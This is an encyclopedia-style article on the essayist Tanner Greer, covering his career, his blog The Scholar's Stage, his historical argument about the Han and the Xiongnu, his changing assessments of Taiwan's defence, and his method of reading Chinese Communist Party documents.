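# Tanner Greer: his career, The Scholar's Stage and his writing on Chinese strategy

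## Greer's career and his blog, The Scholar's Stage

Tanner Greer is an American essayist who writes on Chinese politics, military strategy and the history of China and the United States. He started his blog, The Scholar's Stage, in 2007 and signs it "T. Greer". He now works mainly at the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank in New York, as deputy director of the Open Source Observatory, which finds, translates and annotates Chinese documents. *Tanner Greer*, a profile from the 21st Century China Center at the University of California San Diego, lists this post, as does the Foreign Policy Research Institute (FPRI) in Philadelphia, where he is also a non-resident fellow in the Asia Program.

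Most of Greer's writing on China concerns the Chinese Communist Party. The Party has ruled the People's Republic of China since 1949, and it had about 90 million members when Greer discussed it in 2020. Xi Jinping has led it since 2012. Taiwan, an island of some 23 million people, lies outside its control. The Nationalist government retreated there in 1949 after losing a civil war to the Communists, and Taiwan has since become a democracy with its own army. The Party claims Taiwan as part of China and has never ruled out taking it by force. Beijing's official view is that unification is non-negotiable, according to *ETA Episode 141 Transcript*, from the University of Melbourne podcast Ear to Asia. The United States sells Taiwan weapons but has no formal diplomatic relations with it, and has long left open whether American forces would fight for it.

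### From Hawaii to Washington

Greer earned a bachelor's degree in history and politics from Brigham Young University-Hawaii in 2015. He writes in *About the Author*, a short biography on his blog, that he specialized there in the wars of ancient China. In a post that year titled "Traveling", Greer (2015) told readers that he would leave Hawaii in two weeks. Author notes to two magazine reviews place him in Taipei, Taiwan, in April and November 2016.

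He also taught in Beijing. In *How I Taught The Iliad to Chinese Teenagers* he describes two seminars for final-year students in the international department of a selective high school, who were about to leave for universities abroad. One covered ethics, and its students had to spend one day a week living by the ethical system they were studying. The other covered war, and half of it was on Homer's *Iliad*. Greer spent about a year preparing that course. His students had no stake in the Western argument over whether schools should teach the classics, and he found this clarifying because the poem could interest them only as a human story. He says only that he taught the seminars "several years ago". But he mentions surveying American professors in 2017 about the weaknesses of their Chinese students, and describes class discussions he designed to fix one of them, so he probably taught the seminars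 between two stays in Taiwan.

Greer's second stay in Taiwan can be dated more firmly. He told the podcast ChinaTalk, in *Scholarstage on War in Taiwan, China Watchers, and Xi's Theory of History*, that he had spent the past year there, much of it on military reporting. The host, Jordan Schneider (2020), posted the episode on the website Lawfare on 31 August as *Scholarstage on Xi, War in Taiwan, the CCP Toolkit*. For his reporting, which is related to his essays on Taiwan's defence, Greer visited about half of the beaches where an invasion force could land.

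Greer worked freelance in these years. When he wrote *An ideological disarmament agreement?* for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, in August 2020, the institute described him as a journalist and researcher. He also did some consulting for government and private clients. In 2022 he founded the Center for Strategic Translation, which translates Chinese political texts into English. He moved to Washington at some point and, according to the life sketch, will stay there at least until he finishes a book.

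Greer's own pages are out of date. *About the Author* still describes him as an independent researcher, and his introduction to his Substack newsletter describes him as director of the Center for Strategic Translation. The San Diego and FPRI profiles give his current post at the Observatory, but not the date he started. Neither mentions the Center, and both go straight from his work in journalism to the Observatory. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Inside China* lists the Observatory as part of a larger programme, the China Strategy Initiative.

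### The blog and its readers

Greer started The Scholar's Stage in December 2007. In *Requiem for the Strategy Sphere*, he explains that he chose the name mostly for its alliteration, and with some irony, since he had no credentials to justify it. He wanted to show that an amateur who read enough could do as well as professional commentators. By his own account, the early posts failed to show this, and most drew ten or twenty hits. He later deleted the whole first year out of embarrassment, so the oldest surviving posts date from 2008, the year the blog began according to *On the Future of this Blog*.

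The Scholar's Stage was also inactive for about two years. Greer wrote a farewell, *Closing Down the Shop*, around the end of 2010 and revived the blog in February 2013, according to a note he later added to the post. The farewell is a decent record of how a blogger with no institution behind him found readers at the time. Greer thanked a small circle of other bloggers, including Mark Safranski and those at the group blog Chicago Boyz, for sending him readers, and thanked others for criticism that had prompted many of his best posts.

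In *Welcome to the new Scholar's Stage*, which marks the blog's move from Google's free Blogspot service to a separate website, Greer says he became "reliably interesting" in 2013 or 2014. By the time of the move, most essays drew tens of thousands of hits. He had started as a "no-name pseudonymous blogger" and later signed as T. Greer. When he published an article as Tanner Greer in January 2017, a reader commented under *The Cambodian Tilt Towards China* that the article had sounded like the blog, and that they hadn't known his first name.

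In 2015 alone, the blog's posts covered the Mongols' own explanation of their conquests, Sunzi's *Art of War*, the migration of Black Americans in the early twentieth century, and whether American policymakers read books. A survey of readers found them split almost evenly between left and right, and evenly among those who came for international affairs, for history, and for culture and literature. The survey includes only readers who chose to answer, but their range of interests is consistent with the range of the posts.

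When Greer opened a page on Patreon, a service through which readers pay writers a regular sum, he wrote that all this cost him money. The blog was by then more than ten years old, and the lowest tier was $5 a month. *Support My Work* describes the fuller scheme that followed. All paying members can use a web forum. The middle tier adds transcripts of the blog's podcast and a monthly list of recommended reading, and the top tier adds a monthly discussion over Zoom. The essays and the podcast stay free. Greer uses the forum partly to post half-formed ideas and let members argue with them before an essay appears. He is rather proud of the podcast's rule that guests discuss something good they have read, never their own new book.

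The Substack newsletter came later and links to what Greer publishes elsewhere. He meant to send it twice a month, but the archive shows twelve issues between 24 July 2024 and 17 August 2025, or roughly one a month. They include a piece on the books Silicon Valley's elite reads (the most popular by a clear margin), nine notes on India and an essay on the novel *Stoner*.

### An early case: the Han dynasty and the nomads

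Greer's two-part reply to the strategist Edward Luttwak, from autumn 2014, shows how he argues from history. Luttwak had claimed that China's foreign policy today follows a method from the Han dynasty, which ruled from 206 BC to AD 220 and spent much of that time in conflict with the Xiongnu, a confederation of horse nomads to its north. According to Luttwak, the Han first gave the stronger Xiongnu what they demanded, while making their leaders dependent on Chinese goods. The Han then offered an equal partnership that excluded all lesser powers, which left the Xiongnu without allies. Once the Xiongnu had weakened, the Han ended the equal partnership and made them submit. Luttwak saw the second step in modern talk of a "G-2", a world that China and America would manage together.

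In *What Edward Luttwak Doesn't Know About Ancient China*, Greer defends studying ancient states as a way to understand modern politics. His only objection is to using events that didn't happen. He checks the events against an English translation of the Han court historian Sima Qian and the work of modern specialists such as Thomas Barfield and Nicola Di Cosmo.

The policy Luttwak described was real. After the Xiongnu defeated the first Han emperor in 200 BC, the two sides agreed to a *heqin*, or "peace marriage", treaty. The rulers would address each other as brothers, the emperor would send a bride and rich gifts, and markets would open on the border. In Sima Qian's account, the adviser Lou Jing explains that the hidden purpose was for the emperor's grandson to rule the Xiongnu one day, since no grandson would treat his grandfather as an equal. Greer grants Luttwak all of this but points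 to the invasions that followed. In 166 BC, the fourteenth year of Emperor Wen, 140,000 horsemen invaded, burned a palace and sent scouts to within sight of the capital. (Greer puts this 44 years after the treaty, but it was 34.) There were about a dozen major incursions before Emperor Wu chose open war in 133 BC. Greer adopts Barfield's explanation that the gifts were protection money, and that the Xiongnu alternated raids and treaties because each new treaty brought them more than the last.

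The second part explains how the Han won. Nomads could pack up their homes and retreat until a Chinese army ran out of food. The Han began to win when generals who knew the steppe, above all Wei Qing and Huo Qubing, led professional cavalry across the desert in surprise attacks, killed or captured whole communities, and also attacked the Xiongnu's vassals. Greer takes his totals from the historian Chang Chun-shu, who counts about two million fighting men over the many campaigns, more than half of them mounted, and another 10.5 million to keep them supplied. Developing one conquered region cost 100 billion in cash a year, when the government's regular revenue was 12 billion. After about eighty years the Xiongnu fell into civil war and one claimant to the throne submitted. So Luttwak's first step failed, his second never took place because it was the Xiongnu who had insisted on equality, and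 his third took decades of slaughter.

Greer's correction of the story is hard to fault, but his argument has two weaknesses. First, he writes that the nomads never depended economically on Chinese goods, yet in his own account the Xiongnu ruler keeps his followers loyal with Chinese luxuries, and the elite splits once war has cut off the supply. This supports part of Luttwak's idea. Second, a government that believes a false story may still act on it. Greer says early on that leaders' perceptions of the past matter as much as its real patterns, but he offers little evidence of what Chinese people now make of the Han wars, only a quotation about Emperor Wu as the standard of greatness and what one hears from Chinese friends about Xinjiang, the far western region. He is stronger on how many policies Chinese dynasties tried on the steppe. They traded, appeased, set tribe against tribe, built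 walls and conquered, so a modern statesman can find a precedent for almost any policy.

### From the blog to the magazines

The reply to Luttwak was popular, and Greer built on it. In May 2015 he set out a research programme on China's strategic tradition, which Chicago Boyz republished as *The Chinese Strategic Tradition* (2015). Eleven months later he cited that essay in his first outside review, *#Reviewing Shanghai 1937 and Nanjing 1937*, for the online journal The Strategy Bridge, to support his complaint that Western historians neglect China's wars. The review covered Peter Harmsen's books on two battles with Japan. Greer argued that Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, chose to fight at Shanghai because he had to show China's warlords and possible foreign backers that he would risk his best troops. Chiang lost those troops, and his army fought the rest of the war without them.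 Greer put the arguments he had cut for space into a blog post, *Chiang Kai Shek's Gamble*, on the day the review came out.

The second review, The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Fire on the Water & Meeting China Halfway* (2016), is more closely related to his later work. Robert Haddick wanted a stronger American force in the Pacific to deter China. Lyle Goldstein wanted the two countries to exchange small concessions that would build towards large ones. Greer thought both plans rested on an unstated guess about Beijing's motives. Haddick assumed that Beijing felt contempt for American weakness, while Goldstein assumed that it feared American power. Greer himself believed that Party leaders expect the Western-led order to eventually destroy the Party. If so, they can neither back down in front of a stronger military nor settle permanently with the system it protects. He admitted that he could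 not prove this, and guessed that fewer than a hundred people know why Beijing acts as it does. By 2020 he was telling ChinaTalk that outsiders should look for evidence in what the Party writes for its own members.

Foreign Policy first published an article by Greer in January 2017. In it, he argued that Chinese money only partly explains Cambodia's friendship with Beijing, because Cambodians also fear Vietnam and want a great power to hold it off. The opposition party's statement of its position reached Greer too late for the magazine, so he published it on his blog.

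More outlets followed. The publications index on The Scholar's Stage gives these first appearances:

| Date | Outlet | First article |
|---|---|---|
| April 2016 | The Strategy Bridge | Review of Harmsen's two books |
| January 2017 | Foreign Policy | "Cambodia Wants China as Its Neighborhood Bully" |
| March 2018 | The Weekly Standard | "Jordan Peterson Saves the World" |
| December 2018 | The American Conservative | "How the Catholic Church Created Our Liberal World" |
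| April 2019 | The L.A. Review of Books | "China's Anime and Cosplay Obsession" |
| May 2019 | Palladium | "Xi Jinping in Translation" |
| September 2019 | Foreign Affairs | An essay on Taiwan's defence strategy |
| March 2020 | The Washington Examiner | "Pornography Restriction for Realists" |
| March 2020 | The National Review | "Learning the Wrong Lessons from Reform Conservatism" |
| May 2020 | Tablet | "China's Plans to Win Control of the Global Order" |
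| August 2020 | The Lowy Institute | Two contributions to a debate on China |
| July 2021 | City Journal | "Escaping Only So Far" |
| March 2022 | The New York Times | "Realism Must Guide our Reaction to Russia's Invasion" |
| March 2023 | Al Arabiya | "China's Peaceful Slogans are Replaced by Dark Thoughts" |
| October 2024 | FPRI | "The Battle to Shape Trump's China Policy" |

The blog probably led to these opportunities, though this is inferred from the order of events. The Strategy Bridge's author notes in 2016 mention only Greer's research interests and The Scholar's Stage, with no employer or degree. Foreign Policy became his most regular outlet, with twelve articles by April 2025. Palladium, whose publisher later housed his translation centre, ran eight.

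## Writing on whether Taiwan can defend itself

In September 2018 Greer published "Taiwan Can Win a War With China" in Foreign Policy. Two years later he said he could no longer endorse the title. Much of his writing on Taiwan since 2019 is about why an island that should be so hard to invade has prepared so badly, and what the United States should do about it.

### The 2018 case: invasion as a gamble

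Greer argued that Taiwan might well fight off a Chinese attack even without direct American help. He took most of his evidence from two studies, which he introduced in the article's opening paragraphs, quoted in The Glittering Eye's *China vs. Taiwan*. One, by Michael Beckley, a political scientist at Tufts University, relied on historical comparisons and Pentagon simulations. The other, by Ian Easton of the Project 2049 Institute, a think tank near Washington, relied on studies by Taiwan's defence ministry and on manuals of the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces. In a companion post on The Scholar's Stage, *Taiwan Can Win a War With China*, Greer warned that anyone who knew both studies would find little new in his article. He later estimated that about 70 per cent of it came from Easton, 15 per cent from Beckley and 15 per cent from himself.

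The argument starts with the weather in the Taiwan Strait, which allows a transport fleet to cross only in April or October. Easton estimated that Taiwan, Japan and the United States would notice preparations more than 60 days before a war, and would be certain of an invasion more than 30 days before the first missile. In the extracts in Isegoria's *Taiwan can win a war with China* (2018), Greer writes that Taiwan could use that time to move its commanders into mountain tunnels, get its fleet out of port, lay mines and arm 2.5 million reservists. A reader of that blog suggested that the PLA could rehearse an invasion every time the weather allowed, and one day go through with it. Greer replied that the PLA didn't have enough ships and would have to commandeer China's merchant and fishing fleets, which it could hardly do twice a year.

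The best answer to this comes from Defense Priorities, a Washington think tank that favours a smaller American military role abroad. In its scenario, the attackers are mostly infantry, many in small boats, under cover of missiles, drones and aircraft. The heavy armour comes later, so they don't need a huge sealift at the start. If this is right, Taiwan might get much less warning than Easton thought.

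Greer described the crossing through the eyes of an imaginary Chinese private. His ship passes torpedoes, air-launched missiles and minefields up to eight miles wide. Only 13 beaches on the west coast are suitable for a landing, and Taiwan has already prepared them with tunnels, supply depots and razor-leaved plants. The private's life depends on whether Chinese aircraft have found Taiwan's mobile guns and missile launchers. According to figures Greer took from Beckley, 88,500 tons of bombs did not destroy a single Iraqi mobile launcher in the Gulf War of 1990 to 1991, and NATO destroyed only three of Serbia's 22 mobile missile batteries in 78 days. Anyone who gets off the beach has to fight through booby-trapped cities full of reservists.

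It is less clear how many of these obstacles exist. When a reader asked, Greer answered that the PLA describes them as real in its sources, or at least tells soldiers to be ready for them. But an army has good reason to train for the worst, so the manuals are better evidence of what the PLA fears than of what Taiwan has built. Defense Priorities gives little attention to the fighting after the landing. It holds that China would almost certainly capture the island once its troops had a foothold, which Greer denied.

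Greer concluded that Taiwan could deter an invasion without matching China's military budget, because cheap, accurate missiles and mines favour the defender and could make an attack a "staggeringly risky gamble". *The Taiwan Temptation*, from Stanford's international security centre, CISAC, is more pessimistic about Beijing's thinking, arguing that Chinese leaders once saw a campaign to take the island as a fantasy and now see it as a real possibility. Greer himself worried in 2018 about Taiwanese morale. In one poll, 65 per cent of Taiwanese had no confidence that their military could hold off the PLA, and the soldiers he had interviewed on his trips were just as gloomy. He blamed this partly on a badly run conscription system and partly on ignorance of how strong the island's defences were.

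### Why Taiwan buys tanks

A year later, in the Foreign Affairs essay *Taiwan's Defense Strategy Doesn't Make Military Sense*, Greer (2019) examined what Taiwan was buying. In June 2019 the defence ministry announced that it was buying 108 tanks for $2 billion and Stinger anti-aircraft missiles for $250 million from the United States. President Tsai Ing-wen's government had also promised $8 billion for 66 F-16 fighters, equal to 70 per cent of that year's military budget. About a tenth of the defence budget was going to home-built submarines.

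Greer approved of the Stingers and almost nothing else. He argued that tanks move badly through mountains, rice paddies and dense cities, and that the PLA would not land until it controlled the air, so tanks massed near the beaches would be easy targets. Chinese missiles, he argued, would destroy most of the F-16s on their runways. This is hard to reconcile with the 2018 essay, in which F-16s fly out of mountain bunkers to sink Chinese transports, while submarines torpedo others.

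According to Greer, American analysts who had visited Taiwan agreed that it should instead buy weapons that are cheap, numerous and easy to hide. They wanted missile boats, minelayers, underwater drones, mobile anti-aircraft batteries and anti-ship missiles, with reservists and civilians trained in guerrilla warfare. Such a force could prolong the fighting until allies arrived, and that prospect might deter China from attacking, but the force could not clear the sky of Chinese fighters or defend Taiwan's claims in the South China Sea.

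Greer argues that Taiwan's leaders didn't listen because they were buying symbols, and had good political reasons to. Few countries recognise Taiwan, so the opposition can use any slight from abroad against the party in power. When El Salvador switched recognition to Beijing in 2018, the opposition Kuomintang (KMT, the Nationalists) demanded an apology from Tsai's Democratic Progressive Party (DPP). Without a formal alliance, arms sales are also one of the few visible measures of American support. A DPP official told Greer that the tanks would show the party "can lead on defense". Another official had told a different research team why Taiwan wanted stealth fighters and not drones: "You can't create a hero pilot of a UAV." This account is plausible, but it rests on few interviews, some of them conducted by other researchers.

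It also leaves out a military reason for conventional weapons. *Taiwan's Defence Against Multifaceted Threats*, a University of Nottingham paper, summarises the view of the scholars Michael Hunzeker and Alexander Lanoszka that Taiwan, on a tight budget, has to deter an invasion and also handle "grey-zone" provocations, meaning Chinese pressure short of war. They would still spend most of the money as Greer's analysts advise, but keep a small conventional force.

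Hioe (2020), writing in the Taiwanese magazine New Bloom, objected that Washington largely decides which arms to sell, and that Taiwan has to accept what it gets to show that its relationship with Washington is still active. Hioe is right that Greer says little about the seller. But Hioe's examples of weapons that Taiwan wanted and American presidents refused to sell are better fighters and submarines, which Greer thought Taiwan wanted too much.

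In a companion post on The Scholar's Stage, *Why Taiwanese Leaders Put Political Symbolism Above Military Power*, Greer wrote that no number of op-eds would change this behaviour, because incentives matter more than ideas. He proposed regular, well-publicised joint exercises on American soil as a more useful symbol for Taiwan's politicians. Taiwan's navy could join RIMPAC, the large multinational exercise held around Hawaii, and its soldiers could learn insurgent tactics alongside American special forces in West Virginia, as Estonians and Poles had done that summer.

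### The bases in Japan

If Taiwan's task is to hold out until help comes, its defense depends heavily on how soon American forces could arrive. Greer addressed part of this problem in another Foreign Policy essay of September 2019, on American bases in Japan, and he quotes the core of it in his Scholar's Stage post *At What Point is Defending Japan No Longer Worth It?* Ten years earlier, China had fewer than 100 missiles that could hit these air bases, and by 2019 it had about 1,000. The first would land six to nine minutes after launch and crater the runways, trapping the aircraft on the ground for the next wave.

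Greer takes nearly all of this from other people's work, mainly a 2017 simulation for the Center for a New American Security. In it, Thomas Shugart and Javier Gonzalez estimated that a surprise attack would destroy more than 200 aircraft, every American runway in Japan and most of the ships in port. RAND war games had similar results. Greer wanted the United States to spread its forces across many more Japanese sites. If Japan refused, he wrote, Americans should ask whether the alliance was worth keeping.

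A reader pointed out that 59 American cruise missiles had done little lasting damage to a Syrian airfield. Greer replied that the missiles had closed it for four days, and that China would need a closure of only a few hours. Another reader thought it would be cheaper to prepare Japanese bases in advance and disperse the aircraft only when war threatened. Greer feared that China would see the dispersal begin and strike first, and compared this to the mobilisation plans of 1914. The American military has since moved some way towards his view of the danger. War on the Rocks, an online defence journal, describes a cut in the forces at Kadena, the air base on Okinawa, as a prudent way to expose fewer aircraft to Chinese missiles.

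### Why Greer changed his mind

Greer first withdrew his 2018 claim on the ChinaTalk podcast in August 2020, and explained why a few weeks later in *Why I Fear For Taiwan*, on The Scholar's Stage. He still thought that geography and technology favored Taiwan. An invasion would be the largest amphibious landing in history, with few usable beaches and no way to hide the preparations. But he had lost confidence in the people who would have to use these advantages.

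This part of his work is mostly first-hand. During nine months in Taiwan in 2019, Greer interviewed two dozen recently discharged conscripts and met army and navy officers, weapons engineers and security specialists from both main parties. He asked the conscripts whether they could find cover in an ambush, help a man with a gunshot wound or find their way with a map, but nobody had taught them how. They had practised shooting only eight to ten times, firing one magazine each time while lying down, and had spent much of their time on army songs and yard work. Greer also met artillery observers who had never seen their own mortars fire. One infantry officer had gone to Thailand at his own expense to learn battlefield first aid.

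Greer thought the reservists were worse. In 2018 he had described them as 2.5 million armed men waiting in the cities. Now he wrote of a million reservists who "exist only on paper", because those he met had no idea what to do if the army called them up. He gave only the air force a good assessment.

Greer had already found soldiers pessimistic in 2018, but he hoped that better information about Taiwan's defences would reduce their pessimism considerably. By 2020 he thought they had good grounds for it. Only one of the two dozen conscripts had left the army more confident that Taiwan could resist.

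Greer put most of the blame on politicians. Each year, defence ministers were asked how long Taiwan could hold out, and they answered two weeks. Greer thought the Americans would need much longer than that to break through China's missile defences. Many in the DPP remembered the army as the instrument of the old dictatorship and didn't trust its generals. *Taiwan's Defense Policies in Evolution*, from the US Air Force's Air University, supports this history. The armed forces began as the KMT's party army, and a military-run security agency enforced martial law. Above all, Greer thought Taiwan's leaders were afraid to ask voters for higher taxes and real military service. He would not support an American promise to fight for Taiwan unless Washington first demanded both.

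Hioe's reply is the fullest criticism of this argument. Hioe wrote that twenty-four conscripts are a tiny sample and that many of Greer's named sources were pro-independence critics of Tsai. Both political camps also had a motive to disparage the army to an American, because independence supporters wanted more weapons and supporters of closer ties with China wanted Americans to give up on Taiwan. These are fair objections to Greer's claims about the national mood, but they weaken his account of training less, since a conscript's memory of how often he fired a rifle has little to do with party politics.

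Their deeper disagreement is about how American commitment affects Taiwan's army. Greer feared that a firm American promise would let Taiwan neglect its army, while Hioe thought that doubt about American help was one reason for the army's low morale. Greer had come close to Hioe's view in Foreign Affairs, where he wrote that America's "ambiguous commitment" was weakening Taiwan's defence by making arms sales so important as symbols. He didn't explain in 2020 how the two ideas fit together.

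Recent assessments mostly agree with Greer about Taiwan's preparation but disagree on whether it would lose. The Stimson Center's *Taiwan's Squandered Defensive Potential* (2025), which its researchers wrote after visiting Taipei, describes a government still debating advanced fighters and young people who still dislike military service. Five years after Greer called the annual Han Kuang exercises a joke, a retired general told the researchers that they were "all for show", although by then they included civil defence drills.

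Writers disagree about morale. *Taiwan's Waning Sense of Contingency and How to Restore It* (The Diplomat, 2025) warns that vigilance is fading and that China might mistake public indifference for a lack of will to resist. Kuo and Kish (2025) reject this diagnosis altogether in *Taiwan's Will to Fight Isn't the Problem*.

The outcome of a war is even harder to judge. The Republic of Agora (2023) reproduces the report on a series of war games by the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, in which the invasion usually "quickly founders". However, the defence relies heavily on American submarines and aircraft, and the players assume that Taiwan resists. The games therefore support Greer's view of the geography, but not his original claim that Taiwan could win alone. In an interview with Defense Priorities, Lyle Goldstein sees "a decently high probability" of a successful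 invasion in the next few years.

### Taiwan and the Trump administration

Greer's more recent work on Taiwan is about Washington. His publications index lists "Charting the Future: US-Taiwan Relations After the 2024 Election" among his articles, but the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Charting the Future* (2024) was a panel discussion in New York. Greer spoke on the panel, and Beckley, whose study he had used in 2018, moderated it.

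His main statement is *Did Taiwan Lose Trump?* (2025), a Scholar's Stage response to an essay by Christian Whiton, a former Trump adviser. The United States had just set a 20 per cent tariff on Taiwanese goods and cancelled a stopover in New York by President William Lai, Tsai's successor. Whiton blamed the DPP for alienating Trump's supporters with its progressive politics. Greer called the essay "directionally correct" but wrong in many specifics. He agreed that the DPP had few friends among nationalist conservatives, and he warned against dismissing Whiton's cultural complaint as a fringe view, since the vice president shared that worldview. But he found only some truth in the charge that Trump's circle had turned against Taiwan, since most of these conservatives had not thought about Taiwan enough to dislike it.

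He also denied that the tariff was a judgement on Taiwan. Japan, South Korea and the European Union had each got a 15 per cent rate in return for concessions. Taiwan had made no deal, its president could not call Trump to ask for one, and its semiconductors were exempt anyway. Greer wrote that the stopover had nothing to do with the tariff. By contrast, Goldstein (2025), in *Is Trump pulling back from Taiwan?*, saw a "remarkable shift" in American policy and the first sharp public rebuke of Taiwan in nearly two decades. Greer makes a good case that the tariff was separate from the stopover, but he says little about why Washington cancelled the trip.

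Greer is most convincing on a quarrel he learned about through interviews. In 2024 he spoke to about 40 people in Trump's foreign policy circle, including a small group of defence intellectuals who wanted American weapons to go to Taiwan before Ukraine. Taiwanese diplomats had publicly disagreed, arguing that abandoning Ukraine would encourage China. After the House passed the Ukraine package by 311 votes to 112, the defence intellectuals felt humiliated and concluded that the DPP did not take the threat of invasion seriously. One told Greer that an American commitment might only encourage Taiwan to neglect its own defence, which is close to what Greer had written in 2020. By 2025 almost all of the group, which numbered fewer than 15, had jobs in the administration. Greer thought the KMT's fights over the defence budget had damaged their view of Taiwan more than anything its diplomats had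 said. Those fights have continued, and the KMT has repeatedly blocked Lai's proposed special defence budget.

The Taipei Times (2025) rejected the premise that Taiwan had lost Trump, arguing that his foreign policy was never meant to support small democracies unless they were useful to him. Later events have not settled whether Taiwan has lost him. The Taipei Times reported that the administration announced a record $11.1 billion arms package for Taiwan on 17 December 2025. Shortly after Trump visited China in 2026, the host of a Hoover Institution talk on Taiwanese support for self-defence noted that he had made disputed remarks about whether the United States could and would help defend the island.

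## Reading and translating Communist Party documents

Any judgement about a war over Taiwan depends partly on what Beijing wants, and Greer gets most of his evidence about that from the Chinese Communist Party's own texts. His central claim is that the Party states its aims fairly openly in the speeches, directives and journals it produces for its members. He advises reading these texts and taking them seriously.

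He explains this openness by the Party's size. In *Why We Need the Center for Strategic Translation* (2022), an essay for Palladium, Greer calls the Party "the world's largest coordination problem". Because leaders in Beijing can't send 96 million members detailed orders for every situation, they condense their plans into slogans and repeat them endlessly. Officials must work out for themselves what the slogans require, so the slogans can't be secret.

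Greer takes part of this explanation from Timothy Heath, a specialist on the Party's ideology, whom he quotes in *Xi Jinping Explains His Political Philosophy* on The Scholar's Stage. Heath's example is the phrase "socialist harmonious society". Most Chinese people make fun of such language, but officials recognise the phrase as a heading for policy on healthcare, retirement and education. Greer adds that cadres, the Party's officials, read its main theory journal, *Qiushi*, but the average Chinese person doesn't.

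### From one passage to a policy

The method is easiest to follow in *Xi Jinping in Translation* (2019), a speech by Xi that Greer translated and introduced for Palladium. Xi gave the speech to the Party's new Central Committee behind closed doors in January 2013, shortly after he became leader. *Qiushi* didn't publish a long version until April 2019. Greer warns that outsiders don't know what changed in the text between those dates, but he takes its publication as a sign that the leadership thought it relevant to the problems China faced at the time.

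In one passage Xi asks why the Soviet Union disintegrated, and answers that "an important reason is that in the ideological domain, competition is fierce!" He argues that the Soviet communists spread so much confusion by repudiating Lenin and Stalin that their party organisations barely functioned and the party lost control of the army. The rest of the speech uses religious vocabulary. Xi wants members to have "faith" (*xinyang*), to be "devout" (*qiancheng*) and to be ready for sacrifice. From this vocabulary and the Soviet passage, Greer infers that Xi fears his own officials have stopped believing and sees this as a danger to the regime.

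Xi concludes that if the Soviet party fell because it disowned its past, the Chinese party must stop critics from using the deaths and poverty of the Mao years against it. He tells the committee that the history of those years is a political issue. Greer goes further and concludes that Xi sees China in a contest of systems with the capitalist world, where the threats to his own system are ideological, not military or economic.

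Most of this is well supported. Xi expects a "long period of cooperation and of conflict" between the two systems and hopes China will end up in "the dominant position". But Greer overstates the last step when his introduction has Xi declare that the Soviet Union fell "because ideological competition is fierce", which presents one important reason as the whole explanation. Xi also tells officials to assess the West's real advantages in economics, technology and military power, and to prepare for conflict in each of those areas.

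### What Greer concludes about Chinese strategy

A year later Greer extended this reading to foreign policy in "China's Plans to Win Control of the Global Order", published in the magazine Tablet in May 2020. He quotes the article at length in *The World That China Wants (II)*, on The Scholar's Stage. He argues that Party leaders fear liberal ideas more than American weapons, and that they want to change the world's institutions because they believe America has built those ideas into them. A leaked Party directive from 2013 lists independent courts, press freedom and universal human rights among the ideas that threaten China with "major disorder". Greer also quotes Jiang Zemin, a former Party leader, who said that the old international order "has to be changed fundamentally".

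According to Greer, the Party regards censorship and intimidation as stopgaps, and will feel safe only once it has discredited liberal values altogether. Xi calls the world he wants "a community of common destiny for mankind". As Greer describes it, military alliances would dissolve as countries moved into China's economic orbit. China would not force anyone to copy its system, but human rights and free elections would look like the local customs of a few Western countries. This would take decades. Greer conceded that Dan Tobin and Nadège Rolland, researchers whose work he drew on, would probably think the full story more complicated than his short essay suggests. He says in *The World That China Wants (III)* that Tobin's testimony to Congress strongly influenced him.

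The Tablet essay left unexplained how Xi could commit China to a "path of peaceful development" while its defence budget soared and he talked of ideological struggle, sometimes in the same speeches. Greer didn't think he could treat the talk of struggle as sincere and the talk of peace as propaganda. *Xi Jinping and the Laws of History*, a post on his working method, describes how he searched two volumes of Xi's speeches for "peaceful development" and similar phrases, and checked some of them against the Chinese edition. He then read two long essays by Yang Jiechi, who was the Party's most senior diplomat at the time, and the official summaries of a 2018 foreign affairs conference. To interpret ambiguous slogans, he used sources lower in the hierarchy, namely newspaper commentaries and the Party School's social media account. Since Xi and Yang rarely define their terms, Greer inferred the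 meaning of each phrase from the ideas that usually appear beside it.

The result was *The Theory of History That Guides Xi Jinping* (2020), again for Palladium. Greer argues that Xi believes material forces drive history according to laws, and that the Party's job is to identify those forces and move with them. Xi thinks the world is becoming more economically integrated and that power is shifting from the West to developing countries. In such a world, trade, investment and technology are better ways to gain power than war, partly because countries that depend on China are open to economic coercion. On this reading, the Party chose peaceful development as a strategy for restoring China's greatness because it suits the times. Taiwan is Greer's short explanation for why China is building up its forces anyway.

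The essay ends on a worrying condition. If China's restraint depends on a belief that globalisation is irreversible, it might not survive evidence to the contrary. Greer wrote this during the first months of the pandemic, and in 2022 he reported that the Party had changed its assessment. He showed this by following a single phrase through the Party's history:

- Mao said that "war and revolution" defined the age. China armed guerrillas abroad and built factories deep inland, where they might survive a world war.
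- Deng Xiaoping replaced this in the 1980s with "peace and development", which told officials to put the economy before the military. The Party debated the phrase in 1999, after American bombs hit China's embassy in Belgrade, and kept it.
- From 2002 Party leaders added that the first two decades of the century were a "period of important strategic opportunity".
- In October 2022 Xi told the Party Congress that China had entered a period in which "strategic opportunities, risks, and challenges are concurrent".

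Greer concluded that policy could no longer assume a peaceful world, and that threats to the Party's rule now needed as much attention as growth. The political scientist Minxin Pei dates the shift earlier, arguing in *China's Emerging Grand Strategy* that leaders began to put security ahead of development after the trade war of 2018 and previewed the new strategy in their October 2020 blueprint for the next five-year plan. If so, they were already rethinking the strategy when Greer described it in July 2020. He had relied heavily on speeches from 2013 to 2018, and official slogans can evidently lag behind their writers' thinking.

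*The Five Fundamentals of Chinese Grand Strategy*, from August 2024, is Greer's most concise statement of his views and grew out of an eight-minute talk at a British policy forum. It argues that the Party's overriding goal is to restore China to the glory and influence of its past. To do this, the Party believes it must lead a technological transformation as large as the industrial revolution. It sees the greatest threat as ideological, and in a globalised world it has to meet that threat abroad as well as at home. It expects to reshape the world order mainly with economic tools. Taiwan is the exception, because economic tools have failed there and war is a real possibility. Greer admitted that he had not yet written a properly sourced explanation of why Beijing would use force against Taiwan, a surprising gap given how much he had written about the island's defences.

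### The Belt and Road: a strategy without control

Greer's essays on the Belt and Road Initiative show what reading Party documents can miss. The initiative, which Xi launched in 2013, covers Chinese-backed railways, ports, power stations and other projects across much of the world. "One Belt, One Road, One Big Mistake", Greer's December 2018 essay in Foreign Policy, excerpted on The Scholar's Stage, calls it a financial and strategic disaster. Even China's state-run banks had spent three years trying to limit their involvement. Greer argued that the initiative kept growing because Xi had attached his name to it and the Party had put it in its constitution, so attacking it meant attacking the Party. He worried most that Xi might be just as badly informed about his armed forces.

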